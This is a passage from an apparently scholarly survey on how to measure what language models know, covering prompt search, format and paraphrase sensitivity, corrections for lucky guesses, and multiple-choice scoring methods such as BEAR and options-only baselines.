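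Plausibility is closer to factual knowledge than grammar is. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) reused the sentence pairs from *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models*, such as one in which a nanny tutors a boy and its reverse, in which the boy tutors the nanny. They tested the base and instruction-trained versions of three seven-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT.

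Log probabilities worked for all six versions. They favoured the plausible sentence in 71–82% of pairs like the one about the nanny and in 91–97% of the easier pairs. Prompts worked much less consistently. Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all four prompts that the researchers designed. Mistral's results on the harder pairs show how much depended on the choice of prompt:

| Method | Chance level | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruction-trained |
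|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities | 50% | 82% | 73% |
| Show both sentences and ask which is more plausible | 50% | 63% | 84% |
| Use a longer prompt that first defines plausibility | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ask for a rating from 1 to 7 | 50% | 46% | 61% |
| Ask of each sentence whether it is plausible | 25% | 14% | 46% |

Kauf and colleagues recommend log probabilities as the more dependable measure, and they are for someone who has no time to test prompts, but the highest figure in the table comes from a prompt. After instruction training, Mistral does worse when measured by log probabilities but much better on the question about both sentences, so using only one measure could lead someone to conclude that the model had lost some knowledge of events or gained a lot. Instruction training may instead have left that knowledge much as it was and changed which format brings it out. It therefore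 makes sense to try both log probabilities and prompts on a post-trained model.

The researchers also found that the results depend on which words are scored. "The girl had a little beak" is odd on its own but sensible if the girl has dressed up as a canary. Each of the six versions gave "beak" a higher probability after the sentence about the costume than after an irrelevant one in at least 90% of cases. When the researchers scored the whole sentence, including a later mention of a bright yellow tail, the figure fell to 76–84%, because once "beak" had appeared, the tail was fairly predictable with or without the costume. A test of facts can avoid this problem by scoring only the answer.

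### The search for better prompts

Wording also matters among prompts of the same format. Between 2019 and 2021, several groups looked for templates that would work better than the hand-written ones in LAMA. Their results are for BERT-base, a 2018 model, but the groups found a problem that affects any prompt tuned for accuracy.

Jiang and colleagues collected candidate templates from Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object of a known fact. They kept the words that linked the two, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "x was born in y". They also paraphrased templates by machine-translating them into German and back. They then chose the templates that gave the most right answers on a separate set of Wikidata facts. The resulting collection is called LPAQA.

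Using the best single template for each relation raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 34.1%, and a weighted combination of templates raised it to 39.6%. Even seemingly trivial changes in wording could matter. Replacing "in" with "at" in a template about the positions athletes play raised the score for that relation by 23 percentage points.

For 52.6% of the facts, at least one of the collected templates produced the right answer. This figure may overstate what BERT-base had stored, because with dozens of templates, one could produce the right answer by chance.

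AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues published in 2020, doesn't require a prompt to make sense. It puts a few arbitrary tokens between the subject and the blank. It then replaces them one at a time, looking for the token that most increases the probability of the right answers to about 1,000 training facts per relation. The prompt it found for citizenship includes the words "badminton pieces internationally representing".

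Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, went further with a method called OptiPrompt. BERT-base converts every token into a vector of 768 numbers before processing it. OptiPrompt skips the tokens and adjusts the vectors directly, so a prompt no longer has to correspond to any words. The model's own parameters stay fixed. For each relation $r$, the method minimises

$$L_r = -\frac{1}{|D_r|} \sum_{(s,o) \in D_r} \log P(o \mid t_r(s))$$

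where $D_r$ is the set of training facts and $t_r(s)$ is the prompt with the subject $s$ filled in. This is the average surprisal of the right answers, apart from the base of the logarithm. The best version started from the vectors of the hand-written template.

| Prompts for BERT-base | All of LAMA | The two relations about capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 68.0% |
| LPAQA, best single template | 34.1% | 65.0% |
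| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 58.0% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 59.6% |

The hand-written templates did best in the right-hand column, which covers capitals. Every place has its own capital, so a prompt cannot gain much there by favouring common answers. This result does not fit the idea that the searches simply found better ways to reach stored facts. Zhong and colleagues suggest that few prompts work well for capitals and that the search has trouble finding them. That may be true, but we would also expect this result if much of the gain elsewhere came from guessing.

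### Facts from a network that has none

The training facts could hint at LAMA's answers even though none of them appeared in LAMA. Learning that Dante was born in Florence doesn't tell someone where John Donne was born, but facts about different subjects follow common patterns. Zhong and colleagues measured how much these patterns help predict the answers.

They first built a simple classifier that doesn't use BERT. It counts which words in subjects' names go with which answers in the training facts. It learned, for example, that organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. It got 24.6% of LAMA right, about four fifths of BERT-base's score with the hand-written templates.

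They then ran the prompt searches on a network with BERT's design but random parameters, which cannot have stored any facts. OptiPrompt still got about 20% of the answers right, almost all of them by making the network give the most common answer for a relation. AutoPrompt got none right, but it can also exploit common answers. With the trained BERT, it found prompts for six relations that produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. Its prompt for the position a person holds made BERT answer "bishop" for everyone.

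Questions about continents are the clearest case. BERT-base got 25.4% of them right with the hand-written template and 86.3% with OptiPrompt. But the right answer is Antarctica for 72% of the places in this part of LAMA, and the random network scored 72.3%. BERT's answer for Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, was "Wales" with the hand-written template and "Antarctica" with OptiPrompt. "Wales" isn't a continent, but it reveals more about what BERT had stored.

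The same control casts doubt on one of LPAQA's largest gains. When Jiang and colleagues replaced "x is affiliated with the y religion" with "x who converted to y", accuracy on religion rose by 60 percentage points. The random network scored 53.7% on that relation by always giving the same religion. Adding even one word can change how often a model gives a particular answer. BERT-base answered "bishop" 9.5% of the time with "has the position of" and 50.9% of the time with "has the position of a". "Bishop" was the correct answer 27.3% of the time.

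To see what was left, Zhong and colleagues divided the facts in LAMA into easy and hard ones. They counted a fact as easy if the word-count classifier could predict it, or if a BERT that started with random parameters or random word vectors could predict it after training on the same facts. They counted the rest as hard.

| Prompts for BERT-base | Easy facts (10,546) | Hard facts (23,493) |
|---|---|---|
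| Hand-written | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Almost all of AutoPrompt's improvement over the hand-written templates was on the easy facts. OptiPrompt also gained 8.7 points on the hard ones, so it probably reached some stored facts that the hand-written templates had missed. For instance, BERT correctly answered with OptiPrompt that the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo, but answered London or Copenhagen with the other prompts. Some of the hard facts, however, may follow patterns that the three controls failed to learn.

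A searched prompt therefore gives no reliable lower bound on what a model has stored. The search selects prompts that produce right answers, whatever their source, so it may reduce $m$, but it can just as well raise $g$, the success rate on facts the model has not stored. A rise from 31.1% to 48.6% could come from either change or both.

Subtracting the random network's 20% does not correct the figure either. It removes too much if BERT had stored many of the facts that the random network got right by luck, and too little if a trained model exploits the patterns better than a random one does.

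Worked examples in a prompt raise the same concern on a smaller scale. If three of four examples about native languages have the answer "French", the model learns from them that "French" is a common answer, as well as learning the format. A researcher can limit this by choosing examples from other relations or examples that all have different answers.

### Colons, capitals and quotation marks

Some changes to a prompt should make no difference. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering style of prompts for 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, while keeping the words and worked examples the same. They measured the spread, which is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats.

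With ten formats per task, the median spread in accuracy was 7.5 percentage points, and for LLaMA-2-13B it reached 76 points on one task. When the smaller LLaMA-2-7B sorted short passages into four kinds of stereotype, it got 4.3% right with the labels "passage:" and "answer:", and 82.6% right without the colons. The scoring compared only the valid answers, so irrelevant output can't explain the low score. Random guessing would get 25% right on a balanced set, so a score as low as 4.3% suggests that the colons pushed the model towards particular wrong answers.

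Format affected larger models too. For GPT-3.5, the median spread over 320 formats was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56. Spreads from different studies are hard to compare, because trying more formats can widen the gap between the best and worst scores but never narrow it. Changing the format could also change which model looked better. If either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was about a 14% chance that the other led by at least two points in another format. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores over several formats instead of a single score.

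These models date from 2022 and 2023. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment that included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two leading commercial models from 2025. They altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. The table gives the loss in percentage points from the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the six tests.

| Model | Accuracy on the original questions | Typos, odd spacing and missing small words | Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | Added text, such as a persona |
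|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that the commercial models are about as sensitive as the open ones. That holds for damaged words but not for pure formatting. Adding five quotation marks at each end of the prompt halved the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B but lowered the commercial models' accuracy by less than two points. The damage to words was heavy, since the typo program was set to alter each word with 50% probability. The questions almost always kept their meaning, but a person would also read them more slowly. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its usual settings might give better results.

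The researchers also estimated how much of the variation in right and wrong answers comes from the prompt. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model answers question $i$ correctly in a share $q_i$ of its versions, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(q_i) + \mathrm{mean}\big(q_i(1-q_i)\big)$$

The first term reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second reflects how much the answers change between versions. The second term made up roughly half of the total for most open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits, because each version ran only once and some answers might have changed on a second run of the same version.

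In an invented example, a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly in every version, 200 in none and 200 in exactly half. Its average accuracy is 70%, the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the second term is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, or 24% of the total. A share of about a quarter can therefore mean that the answers to a fifth of the questions depend on details such as stray spaces. A test with a single version would count about 100 of those 200 answers as known and the rest as unknown, and a different version could reverse many of these results without changing the total score.

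## What do paraphrases of the same question reveal?

A paraphrase changes the words of a question but keeps its meaning, whereas stray spaces and quotation marks leave the words unchanged. A researcher can therefore ask for the same fact in ten or a hundred different wordings. Let $q_i$ again be the share of versions of question $i$ that a model answers correctly. Researchers turn these shares into a score in three ways.

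| Score | Calculation | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Right on at least one | Share of questions with $q_i > 0$ | Some wording brings out the answer, so the model may have stored the fact |
| Right on average | Mean of $q_i$ | People who ask in their own words will get the right answer about this often |
| Right on all | Share of questions with $q_i = 1$ | The model recalls the fact dependably, at least for these wordings |

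Paraphrase tests show how well a model answers people who ask in their own words only if the paraphrases resemble what people actually type. Adding paraphrases can only raise the share of questions the model answers correctly in at least one wording, and can only lower the share it answers correctly in every wording. So neither score can be compared across tests that use different numbers of paraphrases per question.

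### Consistency in ParaRel

LAMA had one template per relation. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) expanded this to 328 templates for 38 relations, a collection called ParaRel. The paper also introduced a measure of consistency, the share of template pairs for which a model gives the same answer. For example, when given three templates for who makes the Nissan Livina Geniss, BERT-large answered Nissan once and Renault, which is wrong, twice. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so the consistency is 33%.

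The models chose among the answers that occur for each relation, which made the task easier than LAMA. BERT-large got 48.1% of facts right with LAMA's own template, 65.7% with at least one template and 29.5% with all of them. Its consistency averaged 61.1%, ranging from 92% for capitals to 44% for owners.

Consistency alone is not evidence of knowledge. A model that always gave the most common answer for a relation would be perfectly consistent but right only 23.1% of the time. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to give similar probabilities for paraphrases of three relations, then tested it on 25 others. When they combined this with ordinary masked-word training, the share of facts it got right on all templates rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. Without the ordinary training, consistency rose from 58.2% to 80.8%, but accuracy fell from 45.6% to 16.9%.

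### Syntax and added information

Two paraphrases can differ in grammar, in how much information they give the model, or in both. *Dissecting Paraphrases* (Linzbach, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) uses LAMA's facts to build ConPARE-LAMA, which varies grammar and information separately. It starts from a plain prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and adds what kind of thing the subject or the answer is. The addition can be a clause, as in "Paris is a city and is the capital of", or a noun next to the name, as in "The city Paris is the capital of".

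RoBERTa, a 2019 relative of BERT, got 20.7% of the Wikidata facts right with the plain prompt. Adding the answer's type to the prompt raised this to 34.0% when the type came in a clause and 25.7% when it came as a noun. Grammar alone made a difference of about eight points. The gain over the plain prompt is less trustworthy, because the researchers picked whichever added type gave the right answer the highest probability.

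RoBERTa answered 6,105 facts correctly with the plain prompt. It got 80% of these right on all three versions with clauses, but only 54% on all three with nouns. These losses are more striking because the researchers had chosen the additions to help.

### MyriadLAMA and the effect of worked examples

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, used many more paraphrases. They wrote five templates for each of LAMA's 41 relations, had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times, and added alternative names for the subjects. Their dataset, MyriadLAMA, has about 6.5 million prompts for 24,643 questions, or about 263 per question. Their set of measures, BELIEF, covers average accuracy, how much accuracy fluctuates between prompts, consistency, and how far a model's confidence exceeds its accuracy.

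| Model and prompt | Average | Best template for each relation | At least one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, whole-word version | 13.6% | 45.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama3-8B, no worked examples | 34.3% | 71.0% | 87.6% |
| Llama3-8B, four examples with the same template | 72.7% | 77.3% | 86.3% |

Four worked examples more than doubled Llama3-8B's average but left its at-least-one score almost unchanged. The simplest explanation is that the model began to give reliably the answers it had previously given only for some wordings. Much of the gain came from showing the model the answer format. Examples from randomly chosen relations, which reveal little about the common answers for the relation being tested, raised the average to 52.1% and the share of one-word replies from 16% to 81%. Examples from the same relation raised the average to 68.7%, and some of that further gain may come from seeing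 typical answers.

Instruction tuning had the opposite effect. With four same-template examples, the base version of Llama2-7B averaged 66.2% and the instruction-tuned version 59.0%. Consistency fell from 42% to 37%, and confidence went from 9 points below accuracy to 21 points above it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that tuning partly destroys factual knowledge. But they prompted the models to fill in a masked word, which is an unusual request for a chat model. Mistral's results on plausibility also showed that instruction tuning can lower one measure while raising another. The tuned model may still have the facts and recall them better when asked a plain question.

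The consistency figures are also too low. Llama3-8B was right 72.7% of the time with same-template examples, so both answers must have been right in at least 0.727² = 53% of prompt pairs, but measured consistency was only 40%. Many pairs of right answers must have counted as different, such as "guitar" and "piano" for an instrument that John Lennon played.

### How repeated tries inflate a score

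Zhao and colleagues treat the at-least-one score as an estimate of how many facts a model contains. With 263 prompts per question, that is risky. Suppose a model has not stored a fact, but each prompt has a 2% chance of producing the right answer by luck. If the tries were independent, the chance of at least one hit in $n$ tries would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^n$$

This gives 18% for 10 tries, 45% for 30 and 99.5% for 263. A model with no stored facts would therefore score about 45% on a test that requires only one correct answer across 30 paraphrases. Its average would stay at 2%, and its all-paraphrase score would be practically zero.

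Real tries are not independent, because they all involve the same model and the same subject. Imagine a test in which 50 cities are each the birthplace of 2% of the people, and a model that has no information about any of these people. If it answers "London" to every paraphrase, it is right at least once for 2% of people, however many paraphrases there are. But if it names a different city for each of 30 templates, and the same 30 cities for everyone, it is right at least once for 60% of people. The average accuracy per paraphrase is 2% in both cases, so dependence can make the inflation much smaller or larger than the formula predicts.

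Different templates favour different answers. For one relation in MyriadLAMA, Zhao and colleagues replaced the subject with meaningless text and measured the probability of the answer "science". It averaged 8.3% across all the templates but reached 52.8% with one.

Since no formula gives the right correction, researchers need to measure the inflation. They could take all the answers a model gives about one person's birthplace and score them against someone else's birthplace. If the answers include the other person's birthplace about as often as the right one, the hits are probably luck. The two people should be similar in nationality, period and fame, or a model that can only identify a name as Dutch will seem to know where the person was born. The control works poorly when the model gives the same answer to every paraphrase, because a single answer rarely matches another person's birthplace.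 People for whom the answers vary, or invented people, give a better estimate of guessing.

The measured rate can then replace $g$ in the earlier correction, $k = (\text{score} - g)/(1 - g)$. For example, if the at-least-one score were 60% and the control rate were 45%, the estimated share of stored facts would be about 27%.

ParaRel reports a crude version of this control, in which always giving the most common answer would be right at least once for 23.2% of facts. A rule that varied its guesses would do better. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT-large lacks many of the facts, and luck is less of a problem for that conclusion. The model failed on every template for 34.3% of facts, and lucky guesses can only have lowered that figure. It might still have answered correctly on some of those facts under other wordings.

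### The gap in newer models

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave paraphrased questions to 13 models, including several from OpenAI and the open Qwen3 family. The factual questions came from SimpleQA, a set of hard questions with short answers, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and two automatic checks removed those that seemed to change the meaning. The researchers also removed the randomness from the models' answers, so any differences had to come from the wording.

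| Model and test | Original question | At least one | Average | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 49.2% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 31.0% | 17.4% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 75.5% | 61.3% | 44.1% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning, TruthfulQA | 81.8% | 87.6% | 80.3% | 69.8% |

GPT-4.1's average over the paraphrases is close to its score on the original questions, but its results on many individual questions changed. When Faghih and colleagues took the majority result over each question's paraphrases, GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of the questions it had originally got right and gained 7.2% of those it had got wrong. Each change amounts to roughly 4% of all questions, so they cancel out. The gains are also evidence against the model having simply memorised the original wording.

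On TruthfulQA, Qwen3-32B's score for answering at least one paraphrase correctly was 31 points higher than its score for answering all of them correctly. Reasoning before answering narrowed that gap to 18 points, though the two runs covered somewhat different questions. Part of GPT-4o's gap reflects caution. It declined to answer 56% of the original SimpleQA questions, so it may have answered one paraphrase correctly and declined another without contradicting itself.

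Faghih and colleagues interpret the at-least-one score as the upper limit of a model's hidden knowledge. They argue that lucky guesses are very unlikely, because even someone who knows that the answer is a city has thousands to choose from. They did not measure how often lucky guesses occur, and another of their experiments suggests that the rate may not be negligible. They asked models to write their own paraphrases of a SimpleQA question before answering it. GPT-3.5 then declined to answer 19.4% of the time instead of 51.3%. Its right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its wrong ones rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so about one in ten of the extra attempts succeeded. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was about one in thirty. Some of these successes may be facts that the models had stored but would otherwise not have given. But if they were guesses, even a success rate of one in thirty would add up over many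 tries.

How often a model answers paraphrases of the same question correctly helps separate lucky guesses from unreliable recall. For 24.2% of SimpleQA questions, GPT-4.1 answered some paraphrases correctly but not all. Its average score was 12.4 points higher than the share of questions it got right on every paraphrase. That gap comes entirely from the questions with mixed results, so it must have answered about half of their paraphrases correctly. Lucky guesses are unlikely to be right that often on questions with many possible answers.

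### Sorting errors with ten paraphrases

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found much lower rates in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, which looked only at questions that a model had answered wrongly in their original form. They gave 30 paraphrases of each question to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, combined with several instructions and sampling methods. If any version produced the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If the model was confidently wrong every time, they called it a confabulation. Of these errors, 62% were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. In the rest, the model expressed uncertainty at some point.

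Most variants of a typical recoverable error still got wrong answers, though. The median share with a right answer was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, or about five and four out of 30. The sample includes only questions that the model first got wrong, which favours low rates, so this does not contradict the GPT-4.1 result. But the label "recoverable" often depends on only a few right answers, and the study has no baseline for how many would occur by chance.

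Kim and colleagues recommend using about ten paraphrases. Labels based on ten agreed with those based on all 30 with a kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some of this agreement arises because the ten are drawn from the same 30. If four of the 30 variants of a missed question succeed, a random ten would still include none of those four about 18% of the time. A label can also be stable but wrong if templates produce correct answers by chance at a steady rate.

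Adding variants of a question can turn a confabulation into a recoverable error, but never the reverse. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the share of confabulations as an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge. This reasoning fails if some correct answers are lucky guesses, because a fact the model never stored can then be counted as recoverable.

There is some evidence that the distinction between recoverable errors and confabulations is real. The study tested 14 existing methods for detecting or correcting errors, giving them only the original question. Seven of these methods look for signs that the model is uncertain, and on average they corrected 29.5% of the recoverable errors they flagged, compared with 3.9% of the confabulations. We would expect this difference if the model had stored the facts behind the recoverable errors. But questions with easily guessed answers could produce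 the same pattern, so this result doesn't replace a control for lucky guesses.

### Do the paraphrases really ask the same thing?

If a paraphrase changes a question's meaning, a model that changes its answer has not necessarily made an error. In ParaRel, human judges accepted 95.5% of the sampled template pairs as paraphrases. For SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues report 96.9% agreement between people and their automatic check. But the chance of including a faulty paraphrase grows with the number of paraphrases, as does the chance of a lucky hit. If 3.1% of paraphrases were faulty and the faults were independent, 22% of questions with eight paraphrases would have at least one faulty paraphrase, which could noticeably lower an all-paraphrase score.

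Faghih and colleagues repeated their analysis of a set of school maths problems using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. The gap between the share of problems solved in at least one paraphrase and the share solved in all of them remained substantial. But for GPT-4.1, the share of problems on which the result for the original wording differed from the majority result across paraphrases fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, so faulty paraphrases may have caused some of the apparent inconsistency. They did not report the same check for the factual questions.

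A paraphrase can also keep the meaning and still give something away, as "which is a country" does in ConPARE-LAMA. Kim and colleagues tested for such clues by measuring how much each paraphrase changed the log probability of the right answer:

$$\Delta I = \log P(A \mid V) - \log P(A \mid Q)$$

Here $A$ is the right answer, $V$ is the paraphrase and $Q$ is the original question. The changes centred on zero for both recoverable errors and confabulations, so the paraphrases didn't help overall. The few that succeeded may have contained a clue, or their wording may have suited the way the model learned the fact. $\Delta I$ would rise in both cases. Testing people who don't know the answer could help distinguish the two. If they guess better from the paraphrase than from the original question, the paraphrase contains a clue.

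### Stable answers without knowledge

A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. BERT-large named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger for all three templates that Elazar and colleagues show. On facts that it never got right, its answers still agreed for 48.1% of template pairs, compared with 65.2% on facts that it got right at least once. Without an answer key, consistency is therefore only weak evidence of a stored fact. The all-paraphrase score avoids this problem because it also requires the answers to be right.

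Some consistent errors are not firmly held. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of confabulations fell from 36% to 4%. Most of the others moved to the category for expressed uncertainty, which requires only one reply expressing uncertainty.

A model can answer every paraphrase correctly by guessing from a name. If it guesses Jean Marais's native language from his first name, it will answer "French" however the question is worded and pass under even the strictest scoring. MyriadLAMA reduces this problem by starting from LAMA-UHN, which leaves out many questions with revealing names. Replacing a name with an alias may not help, because the alias often gives the same hint. PrISM counted agreement across paraphrases only as a sign of confidence and tested for shortcuts separately. The most direct check is to ask the model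 the same paraphrased questions about invented people with French names and see whether it answers "French" just as consistently.

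## What changes when the answers are restricted to a fixed set?

Restricting the answers to a fixed set stops a model from continuing with something other than an answer, which paraphrasing the question does not do. For the capital of Australia, a researcher might list Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth and check which one the model ranks highest. There are three common ways to do this.

Sentence ranking puts each city into the same template and compares the probabilities of the four sentences. It doesn't score continuations like "a popular place to study", but the wording, length and general frequency of each answer still affect the result.

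Letter scoring shows the model the question and all four options, labelled A to D, and compares the probabilities of the four letters. Models usually scored each option separately until Robinson and Wingate showed in 2023 that the lettered format was easy to score, according to *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025). Because every answer is now a single letter, a long or unusual name no longer directly lowers an answer's probability. But the model has to match options to letters, may prefer one letter whatever it stands for, and can compare the options with one another.

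In the third method, the model writes a free-form reply, and a program or a second model matches it to an option. Extra words don't affect the result if the matching works. Mistakes arise when the reply contains two cities, a refusal, or wording that the matcher doesn't recognise.

### BEAR

*BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) applied sentence ranking to the kind of facts that LAMA tests, in order to drop LAMA's rule that every answer must be a single token. RoBERTa splits 88% of 194 country names into several tokens, so the rule would exclude most countries from any test that included RoBERTa.

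To test whether a model knows the capital of Uganda, BEAR fills the template "The capital of x is y" with each candidate answer and computes the log-likelihood of each sentence. In the paper's four-candidate illustration, Kampala gets −6.2, Bandar Seri Begawan −7.1, Thimphu −8.4 and Buenos Aires −9.8. Kampala ranks first, so the model's answer counts as correct. If these are natural logarithms, rescaling the four probabilities to add up to one gives Kampala 65% and Bandar Seri Begawan 26%.

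Scoring the whole sentence $(a_i, t)$ gives the same ranking as scoring the answer $a_i$ given the template $t$, because

$$\log p(a_i \mid t) = \log p(a_i, t) - \log p(t)$$

and the last term is the same for every candidate.

A left-to-right model provides the sentence's log-likelihood directly. For a masked model, the usual substitute is a score computed by hiding one token at a time, but this overrates words that consist of several tokens. BERT splits "souvenir" into "so", "uven" and "ir", and can easily predict the first piece when the other two are visible. BEAR therefore uses a correction by Kauf and Ivanova that also hides the later pieces of the same word. Both kinds of model can then rank the same sentences, and the test compares models only by which sentence each ranks first, not by their log-likelihoods.

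The choice of facts matters as much as the scoring. Within each relation, every answer is right equally often, as in WIKI-UNI, so favouring a common answer doesn't raise a model's score. The researchers removed subjects whose names reveal the answer, such as the Apple Watch, and relations that change quickly, such as where a person lives. They kept only facts with a single right answer and gave preference to well-known subjects. The resulting dataset has 7,731 questions about 60 relations. Most relations have up to 25 candidate answers, but those where each subject has its own answer have up to 60.

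Random guessing would score 4.7%. BERT-large scored 19.9%, and GPT-2 medium, which is about the same size, scored 19.0%. In Cao and colleagues' experiment on LAMA, BERT-large had led GPT-2 medium by 16.5 points. Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model, reached 66.9%. The near tie between BERT and GPT-2 depends partly on the scoring method. When Wiland and colleagues scored only the answer's tokens instead of the whole sentence, accuracy dropped significantly.

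The template still matters when the answers are restricted to a fixed set. On one relation about capitals, BERT-base's accuracy fell by about 80% when the template mentioned a "governmental seat" instead of a capital, while the Llama 2 models' accuracy didn't fall. BEAR scores each relation's three templates separately and reports the average.

### Guessing and the choice of wrong options

With four options, a model that guesses at random is right 25% of the time. Using this rate as $g$ in the earlier correction for lucky guesses, $k = (\text{score} - g)/(1 - g)$, turns a score of 62.5% into 50%. Exams can make the same correction by deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer, so 625 right and 375 wrong answers earn 625 − 125 = 500 points out of 1,000. Balepur and colleagues suggest deducting points this way and letting models abstain, so that a model that abstains where it lacks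 knowledge scores higher than one that guesses badly. The correction is small for BEAR, which has many candidate answers, and lowers BERT-large from 19.9% to about 16% and Llama-2-13B from 66.9% to about 65%.

The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or is equally likely to pick any option. If a model can always rule out two of the four options, its guesses are right half the time, and a score of 62.5% would mean that it knows only 25% of the answers.

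How many options a model can rule out depends on which wrong answers the researcher chose. Associating Canberra with Australia is enough to pick it as the capital over Paris, Tokyo and Lima, but doesn't help with Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, which are also Australian. BEAR's wrong options are correct answers for other subjects, so they are always the right type of thing, but some are still easy to rule out, such as Buenos Aires for Uganda. Suppose, for illustration, that 12 of 60 candidate capitals are African. A model that knows only which capitals those are and that Uganda is in Africa would be right about Uganda 8% of the time instead of 1.7%.

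Wrong options, which test designers call distractors, can also be too plausible. Balepur and colleagues cite a study of commonsense questions in which people rated a supposedly wrong option as the most plausible more than 20% of the time. They recommend that researchers follow educators' rules for writing distractors, which must be definitely wrong but not easy to dismiss.

The share of distractors that the correct answer outranks would be a more detailed score than right or wrong. If the correct answer, Kampala, ranked second among 25 candidates, BEAR would record a failure, even though Kampala outranked 23 of the 24 distractors. This score would show partial knowledge, but adding implausible distractors would inflate it.

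### Right answers without the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how well a model can do without seeing the question. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right answer from the options alone, then tested it on sets of options it had not seen.

| Test | Random guessing | Trained on the options alone |
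|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro is a harder successor to MMLU with ten options instead of four, some of them written by GPT-4 Turbo. Random guessing scores 10% on it, down from 25% on MMLU, but the model that saw only the options did about equally well on both tests. Wrong options written by a language model may differ in style from the right answer, which would make them easy to spot. Attempts to remove such clues can fail. To make a cleaner version of HellaSwag, a test about how short descriptions continue, other researchers selected some of its questions and called the result GoldenSwag. The options alone were enough to score 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

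These figures measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it an ordinary model uses. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that also sees the question may not use the clues. If an ordinary model did use them fully on MMLU, its guessing rate would be 39% instead of 25%, and a score of 62.5% would correspond to knowing about 39% of the answers instead of 50%.

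Option labels can also bias the answers. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* cites a 2024 finding by Zheng and colleagues that models tend to choose certain labels, such as "A", because those tokens are more probable to begin with. Suppose a model knows 40% of the answers and chooses A for the rest (invented figures). It scores 55% if A is right for a quarter of the remaining questions, and 64% if A is right for 40% of them.

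Researchers can detect a preference for an option's position by asking each question several times with the options in different orders. A model that always chooses A will fail this test, but one that recognises the right option by its style will still pass. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) examined only questions that models had answered correctly in every order, and found that the models often treated other options as correct to some extent too. A consistent choice may therefore mean only that the model rated the other options lower.

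Several newer proposals change the score. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) factors in how consistently a model answers when the choices change. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* introduces a score meant to isolate how much the question shifts the options' probabilities, an aim similar to that of Holtzman and colleagues' correction. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) argue that, for medical exams, a single accuracy figure is a poor proxy for competence.

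### Models trained on the same content

Sentence ranking avoids the bias towards particular letters, but it depends on how the test's author worded each answer. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Meta researchers tried to measure this effect using models trained on the same content in different words. They trained some models from scratch on English web text and others on a Spanish machine translation of it, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each language had its own tokeniser, and a token covered about five characters in both. They also trained a one-billion-parameter model on English text translated into Spanish and back.

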